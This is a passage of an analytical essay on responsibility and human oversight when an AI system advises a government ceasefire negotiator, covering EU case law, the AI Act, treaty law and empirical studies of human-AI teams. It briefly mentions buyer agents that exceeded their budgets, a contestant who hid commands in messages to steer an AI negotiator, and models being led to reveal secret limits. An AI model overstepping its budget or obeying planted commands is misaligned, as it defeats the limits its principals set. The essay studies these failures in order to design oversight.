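The negotiator had the transcripts and could have asked for another day, even if the ministry would have disliked it. She read the clause under which the guns would move before the monitors arrived, and an experienced diplomat should have noticed the danger. She was much less likely to notice that the summary left out a remark, and she had no independent way to test the estimate of 22 kilometres, though she did lower it to 20. It would be fair to blame her for the clause, much less fair to blame her for the distance, and hardly fair at all to blame her for the missing remark.

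The ministry chose the supplier, accepted the default weights and expected an answer by morning. It could have spent a few weeks running the system on old transcripts in which its own diplomats had marked the important remarks, and counting how many the summaries left out. The ministry had more control than the negotiator over the conditions of the decision, and it could have foreseen more.

**The supplier** designed the three-page summary and the shortlist. If it knew that an important remark was lost in one negotiation in five and told the ministry, much of the responsibility passed to the ministry, roughly as Matthias describes for operating instructions. If it knew and kept quiet, it should bear a large share itself.

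**The model's developer** trained a general product and knew nothing about the port. It could foresee that customers would use the model to summarise documents and that some summaries would be incomplete, but not that 400 lives would depend on one of them. Its share of the responsibility seems small, unless it advertised the model for such work. However, if the model's training biased the advice, only the developer could explain or correct the bias.

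On these facts the sceptics are right that plenty of people can answer for the disaster. A real gap in culpability would require a different case. Suppose the ministry had tested the system thoroughly, two analysts had read every transcript, the negotiator had taken a week and written a careful draft of her own, and all of them still believed that the movement would refuse anything under 20 kilometres. Then nobody would deserve blame for the distance. Matthias says the same of a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, and adds that society as a whole bears the cost of such accidents. Even then the minister could explain to parliament what had happened, and the state could compensate the families.

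But the inquiry might not be able to establish all this. The supplier may claim trade secrecy, the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model, and the ministry may have kept only the final text. The responsibility gap that worries Matthias is probably rare in negotiations where people approve the result, but a gap that arises because nobody can prove who did what could be much more common.

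### What the law can reach

European courts have already faced a version of the question of who really decided. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. It could argue that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a rejected applicant could have been left without legal protection, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing. The test comes close to identifying who had effective authority, whatever the formal arrangement.

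In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

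These rulings offer a model for examining a supplier's product without publishing how it works, but they would not help the ceasefire inquiry directly. They protect individuals whose personal data has been processed, not governments that received bad advice, and EU data protection law does not extend to national security.

#### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. High-risk systems include those that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and those that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

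A system that helps an arbitrator decide a commercial dispute could therefore come under the duty of oversight in Article 14. One that advises a single party probably would not, since it does not help a neutral body resolve the dispute. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would probably not cover one that advises a ministry on a ceasefire.

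#### Treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers treaties between states, so it does not cover a ceasefire with an armed movement. Suppose instead that the government is fighting a neighbouring state, and that its negotiator forgets her limit of 25 kilometres and commits it to withdraw 28 because that figure was in the system's draft. Under Article 47, the government cannot get out of the treaty because she ignored a specific restriction on her authority, unless it told the other side about the restriction before she gave its consent. But giving that notice would have revealed the figure it most wanted to hide. Governments can avoid the problem by making a treaty subject to ratification, so that the negotiator's signature alone does not bind them.

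Article 48 lets a state invoke an error to invalidate its consent to a treaty. The error must concern a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when the treaty was concluded and that formed an essential basis of its consent. The state loses this right if its own conduct contributed to the error or if the circumstances should have alerted it.

The mistaken 22 kilometres is unlikely to qualify, because it was an estimate of how the other side would bargain rather than a fact on which the treaty rested. A wrong map of the front line would be more likely to qualify, but if the government's own software drew it, the other side would reply that the government had contributed to the error. A notice on the screen that the system can make mistakes might also count as a warning. These are inferences from the wording of a convention decades older than such software, but they suggest that a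 state would usually have to bear the consequences of bad advice from its own machine, much as it does with bad advice from its own officials.

#### Contracts made by software

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. It also bars the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

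Suppose an aid organisation lets a software delegate rent trucks, and the delegate agrees to pay $90,000 a month for trucks that normally cost $9,000. The organisation cannot avoid the contract merely by saying that software made it. But the truck owner probably could not enforce it, because he must have realised that no customer would expect such a price. His claim would be even weaker if he had obtained the price by hiding commands in his messages, as one competitor did in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation contest. No such rule protects the ceasefire negotiator, who read the text and approved it herself.

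### Secrecy and ratification

A forum would find it hard to examine a negotiation because much of the evidence it needs is secret. The inquiry into the ceasefire would want the estimate of 22 kilometres, the ministry's priorities and the packages that the system rejected. Publishing them while the war continues would help the movement. A small parliamentary committee could examine them in private and still question the minister and demand changes. It would also need access to the supplier's settings and tests, and the ministry would have to secure that access in the contract before anything went wrong.

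Ratification gives a forum power, and Bovens counts a veto among the consequences an actor may face. But ratification comes before anyone knows how the agreement will work out, whereas accountability in his sense is retrospective. The people who ratify also see only the final text. The cabinet approved the withdrawal package without seeing the shortlist or the seven packages left off it.

The cabinet is no longer well placed to judge the text because it approved it. Its members can say they relied on the negotiator, who can say she relied on the system. They also have an interest in blaming one of the two. Parliament, a court or an independent inquiry would be a better forum, provided it had not also ratified the agreement.

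Some parliaments get involved earlier. Bovens gives the example of the Danish parliament's very active committee on European affairs. Ministers may have to explain their positions to it before negotiations in Brussels, and change them if the explanation is unconvincing. A committee of this kind could ask how the ministry had arrived at its priorities and what the software had left out, while the answers could still affect the deal. But more people would then know the government's negotiating limits.

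Secrecy also affects who gets the blame. After the attack, the public knows the text of the ceasefire and the name of the woman who negotiated it, but may not know that the ministry used an advisory system. To explain why she offered 20 kilometres, she would have to mention an estimate that her ministry has classified.

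## What keeps the decision with the human, and what does it cost?

The ceasefire negotiator could have rejected every package and rewritten every clause, but the system still wrote most of the text that left the town exposed. Many governments rely on a similar right to overrule the system to make their use of algorithms acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that prescribe human oversight. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Such policies aim to combine the consistency of software with a person's ability to respond to unusual circumstances.

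Green thinks policies that require human oversight mostly fail, because research shows that people cannot reliably do the checking assigned to them. He argues that the policies also do harm by leading governments to adopt faulty tools on the assumption that somebody will catch the errors. When nobody does, agencies and vendors can blame the official who had the last word, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

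A third view is that human intervention often makes the result worse. Someone with a veto can reject good advice as easily as bad, and the "human filter" in the chip game may have done so.

### What a human adds to the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the review is close to a test of AI advice that a human can reject. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results came with a measurement of the AI working alone.

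The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare tasks with different scoring.

| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 review, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026 review, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, +0.53 means a randomly chosen person with AI does better than a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time. Under the same assumption, −0.35 means a person and AI together do better than the better of the two alone about 40% of the time.

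A person who overrides an AI's answer may correct a mistake or spoil a right answer. In one experiment in the 2024 review, an AI detecting fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, and people alone were right 55% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, so for every hundred hotel reviews, people spoiled four more answers than they corrected. The same researchers tested people on photographs of birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, so they corrected 17 more answers per hundred than they spoiled.

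This pattern held across the 2024 review. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, the policies that Green criticises will tend to fail where governments most want to use them, because one reason to buy an algorithm is that it predicts better than the staff.

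Results varied so widely between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use. The second comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because researchers learn which of the two was better only after the test, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be the one that benefited more from luck. In the 2026 review, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

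Either review is even harder to apply to the ceasefire, because nobody can score a negotiator and her system separately on the same war. She is certainly better than the system at predicting what her cabinet will reject, though it is probably better at getting through 400 pages overnight. A government may also prefer to make its own decision even if the machine's would be somewhat better. According to the 2024 review, improving on the unaided human is still a sensible aim where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values.

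Both reviews give some support for dividing the work between people and AI instead of adding a person at the end. In the 2026 review, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better on both comparisons, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that something else about those experiments may explain this. The 2024 review found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. Their average result was positive, but it could easily be due to chance.

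### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate on autonomous weapons for control that goes beyond a nominal right to intervene. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, apply an account of it by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven to software that supports negotiators. The account has two conditions:

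- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons, including when circumstances change.
- **Tracing:** at least one person can be found who understands what the system does and can answer for it.

A veto alone satisfies neither condition. If the cabinet's priorities change and nobody updates the weights behind the scores, the negotiator can still reject any package, but the system no longer tracks the government's reasons. Tracing fails if nobody in the ministry can say what the estimate of 22 kilometres is based on. A delegate that arranges joint patrols within narrow limits, however, might satisfy both conditions without asking the negotiator to approve each step.

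The two conditions can conflict. A system that adjusts its own priorities as the talks develop may track the government's reasons better, but Jonker and colleagues warn that the people responsible for it would probably no longer understand its behaviour. They propose that people and software examine such changes together. The software monitors agreed measures and reports anything unusual. Either side can question the other, the person decides what to change, and a log records the change and the reasons for it.

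Jonker and colleagues give the example of a negotiator who wants a fair outcome. In the ceasefire talks, suppose the government holds 300 prisoners and the movement holds 60. An exchange of 40 for 40 is equal in number, but the government would free 13% of its prisoners and the movement 67%. Software can calculate both percentages, but a person has to decide whether equal numbers or equal proportions matter more. The paper presents a design with a worked example, so we don't yet know whether busy negotiators would have such conversations with their software.

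The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) offers a more practical test. It is a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled with 49 specialists in military, legal, technical and political fields. They define human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. The ceasefire negotiator was fully able to act, since she could have rejected the draft. But with twenty minutes to read it, she had little time to deliberate, and she had almost no way to foresee what the summary would leave out.

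The specialists' recommendations cover a system from the decision to develop it through its retirement. They draw on surveys, interviews and workshops, and many of the practices are already routine for other military equipment. They are therefore a good record of what experienced people think will help, but the project did not measure how much any of them helps.

### Forming a view before the advice arrives

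The simplest remedy is for the negotiator to write down her own estimate before she sees the scores, which gives her something to compare them with and would also help to measure the system's influence. The coach in the chip game likewise gave its advice after players had made a decision, and they usually kept their original decisions. This is good evidence that people who commit themselves first hold on to their own view, but the coach did not clearly improve the groups' results. A negotiator may also hold on to a poor first estimate.

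Writing first may have another benefit. Ma and colleagues cite research in which people who drafted something before asking AI to refine it felt more ownership and found the work more meaningful than people who passively used AI-generated text. Writing first takes a few minutes and carries some risk of a leak, and it works only if she writes before reading anything from the system, including its summary.

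An interface can also force people to think, for example by making them wait or answer a question before it shows a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call such features "cognitive forcing functions" and conclude in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Zhu and colleagues cite this study, among others, in noting that designs that improve results may also demand more effort. Diplomats who could choose their own settings would probably switch such features off, and if a question were compulsory, they might give it a one-word answer at midnight.

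Explanations are a gentler way to encourage thought. The 2024 review found that they made no clear difference, but in the 2026 review, AI that gave explanations was associated with larger performance gains over unaided people, perhaps because language models give more useful explanations than older systems did. These gains don't show that people thought more, since people can also perform better by deferring more to a good adviser.

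### Organising the material without recommending

The ceasefire system could arrange each side's statements under headings and leave the negotiator to put together the packages, without shortlisting or scoring them. Many practitioners would probably welcome this. Ma and colleagues describe field research in which humanitarian negotiators valued AI for finding and organising information but resisted systems that turned their judgements about context into recommendations.

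In Ma and colleagues' refugee camp exercise, the groups with AI covered about 5 to 6 percentage points more of the militia member's objectives, the common ground and the main conflicts than the group without it. They also covered about 8 points more of the issues a deal had to settle. Among people who used the assistant, coverage was about 2.7 points higher for each additional kind of analysis they asked for, such as comparing the two sides or planning a strategy. More capable participants may have asked for more kinds of analysis, so the requests did not necessarily cause the higher coverage.

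The main drawback of this remedy is a different kind of dependence. Ma and colleagues refer to earlier research on an "unprompted-item blind spot", in which people attend to what a decision aid lists and overlook what it omits. If the headings cover interests, red lines and common ground but not timing, a negotiator may prepare thoroughly and never ask when the monitors will arrive. She could reduce this risk by adding and renaming headings herself, but that takes time, and she would need some confidence that the standard list is incomplete.

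### A second adviser

Another remedy is to have a second system read the same transcripts and compare the results. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of leaving out the commander's remark about monitors. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. That is 12% if ρ = 0.5, and 20%, the same as with one system, if the two always fail together.

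Nobody knows the right value of ρ for peace talks. The 2026 review used an agent from a different model family to audit its main agent, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. Two language models trained on much the same text might both treat a passing remark as unimportant. A person who reads the transcripts would probably make mistakes less correlated with theirs. The AutoPractices Project lists review by several operators among the ways to keep people in control of targeting decisions.

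A second adviser gives the negotiator more to read and, if it is software, gives another company access to secret notes. If the two advisers disagree, she has to work out which is right. This may be the most useful effect of having two, because with only one she would not have known there was a question to settle. However, she may feel safer than she should when they agree.

### Letting the system act unless someone objects

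Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise between advice and delegation. The system would queue each proposal with the reasons for it and send it after a set period unless the user vetoed it. They expect this to keep much of the benefit of delegation while restoring users' sense of control, but have not tested it. They also warn that the benefit shrinks if users feel they have to audit everything.

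Suppose the government's system negotiates a timetable for joint patrols and queues 50 messages a day for the negotiator to review, two of which contain a serious mistake. Spending five minutes on each message would take her more than four hours. If she instead checks ten at random and spots every mistake in them, she will catch one in five of the serious mistakes on average. Most would therefore get through unless the software could reliably flag the messages that need checking.

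Under this arrangement, silence counts as consent. A negotiator who dislikes a proposal has to act to stop it, and perhaps explain herself. If she doesn't respond, even because she is asleep, the proposal is approved. She also has to veto it before the message is sent, because the movement cannot forget an offer it has read. The arrangement seems suitable for patrol timetables, where either side can correct a bad entry the next day, but not for deciding how far artillery withdraws.

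### Deciding in advance what stays with people

The AutoPractices Project puts most emphasis on setting limits before anyone builds or buys a system. The limits can concern place, time or type of target, and setting them includes identifying tasks for which AI is unsuitable. Decisions at this stage restrict everyone who comes later, and the toolkit warns that commanders and senior leaders may have less agency than they believe. The negotiator's ministry was in this position when it inherited the default weights.

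A mandate could set similar limits for a negotiation. It might allow software to summarise statements and draft technical annexes but require a person to write any clause on when a withdrawal begins, who monitors it and which prisoners go free. An instruction to a language model is a weak limit on its own, since some buyer agents in experiments exceeded their budgets. It would be safer to have a separate program block any outgoing text that breaks a limit, and to store the 25-kilometre limit where the language model cannot access it, so that nobody can get the model to reveal it.

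Green would go further and require the agency itself to justify in writing any use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, before using it, and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review and approve the justification. He does not want governments to leave decisions entirely to algorithms or to stop using algorithms altogether. Bail research supports his demand for evidence about each use, since the judge in Dane County had good reason to override the tool, while most judges in another study did worse when they overrode theirs.

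A foreign ministry's need for secrecy makes public review difficult, and a private review by a parliamentary committee would have less expertise and face less outside pressure. Rules made in advance also cannot foresee every situation, and officials may waive them in the crises they wrote them for. People also need practice to do the work reserved for them well. Planners who follow the toolkit ask whether routine use will erode human skills, so a ministry might have its diplomats prepare for some negotiations without AI and accept that they will sometimes prepare less thoroughly.

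### Records and shared models

Logs can discourage careless decisions and help people learn from bad ones, but they do not stop a bad decision. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends something like an aircraft's "black box" to store data on malfunctions and accidents, along with information from the people involved. Its contributors want the record to include the system's reasoning. For a language model, the inputs and settings needed to rerun it would be more reliable than its own explanation. Jonker and colleagues would also log decisions not to change anything, such as a decision that the team needs no further expertise. These entries may reveal the most after a failure, so negotiators will be reluctant to write them.

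A model that both sides can examine, like the one in the Law of the Sea talks, lets each check the other's assumptions. Such a model could include a timetable, though not either side's secret limits. If both teams had entered the date the guns would move and the earliest date monitors could arrive, the shared timetable would have shown a period with neither guns nor monitors in place. The drawbacks are that each side has to reveal its assumptions, and that the movement might have noticed the unprotected period first and said nothing.

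### The ceasefire with the remedies in place

Four of these remedies seem strongest for the ceasefire because each addresses a mistake the inquiry found. The table shows what they might have changed and which routes of influence they leave open.

| Remedy | What might have changed | Routes still open |
|---|---|---|
| A first view, written before any AI briefing | The negotiator compares the system's 22 kilometres with her own 17 | What she reads, the first draft, the cost of saying no |
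| A second person who reads the transcripts | Someone finds the remark about monitors | The shortlist, the first number, the pace of the talks |
| A mandate that reserves key clauses for people | She has to write the clause on when the withdrawal begins | What she reads, the shortlist, the system's arguments |
| A timetable that both sides examine | Both teams see that the guns leave before the monitors arrive | The private estimate, the shortlist, the scores |

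Even together, these measures leave some of the system's influence in place. They don't show her the seven packages that the system left out, so she would also need the full list or a package of her own. And they don't make it easier for her to say no unless the ministry also makes its negotiators justify following a score.

The main drawback of the remedies is the time they take. At two minutes a page, 400 pages take one person more than 13 hours, or two people nearly seven hours each. Checking 40 random pages would be quicker, but would have had only a one in ten chance of including the page with the commander's remark. The negotiator would have needed about one more day to use the remedies properly.

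A day's delay can lead to more deaths. Suppose the fighting kills 30 people a day, the delay postpones the ceasefire by a day, and the extra work can at best prevent an attack like the one that killed 400. The delay then saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 30 / 400, or 7.5 percentage points. If the fighting kills five people a day, the threshold falls to 1.25 points. The ministry could only guess at these figures, but it could make those guesses before the talks begin and tell the mediator how long its answers will take.
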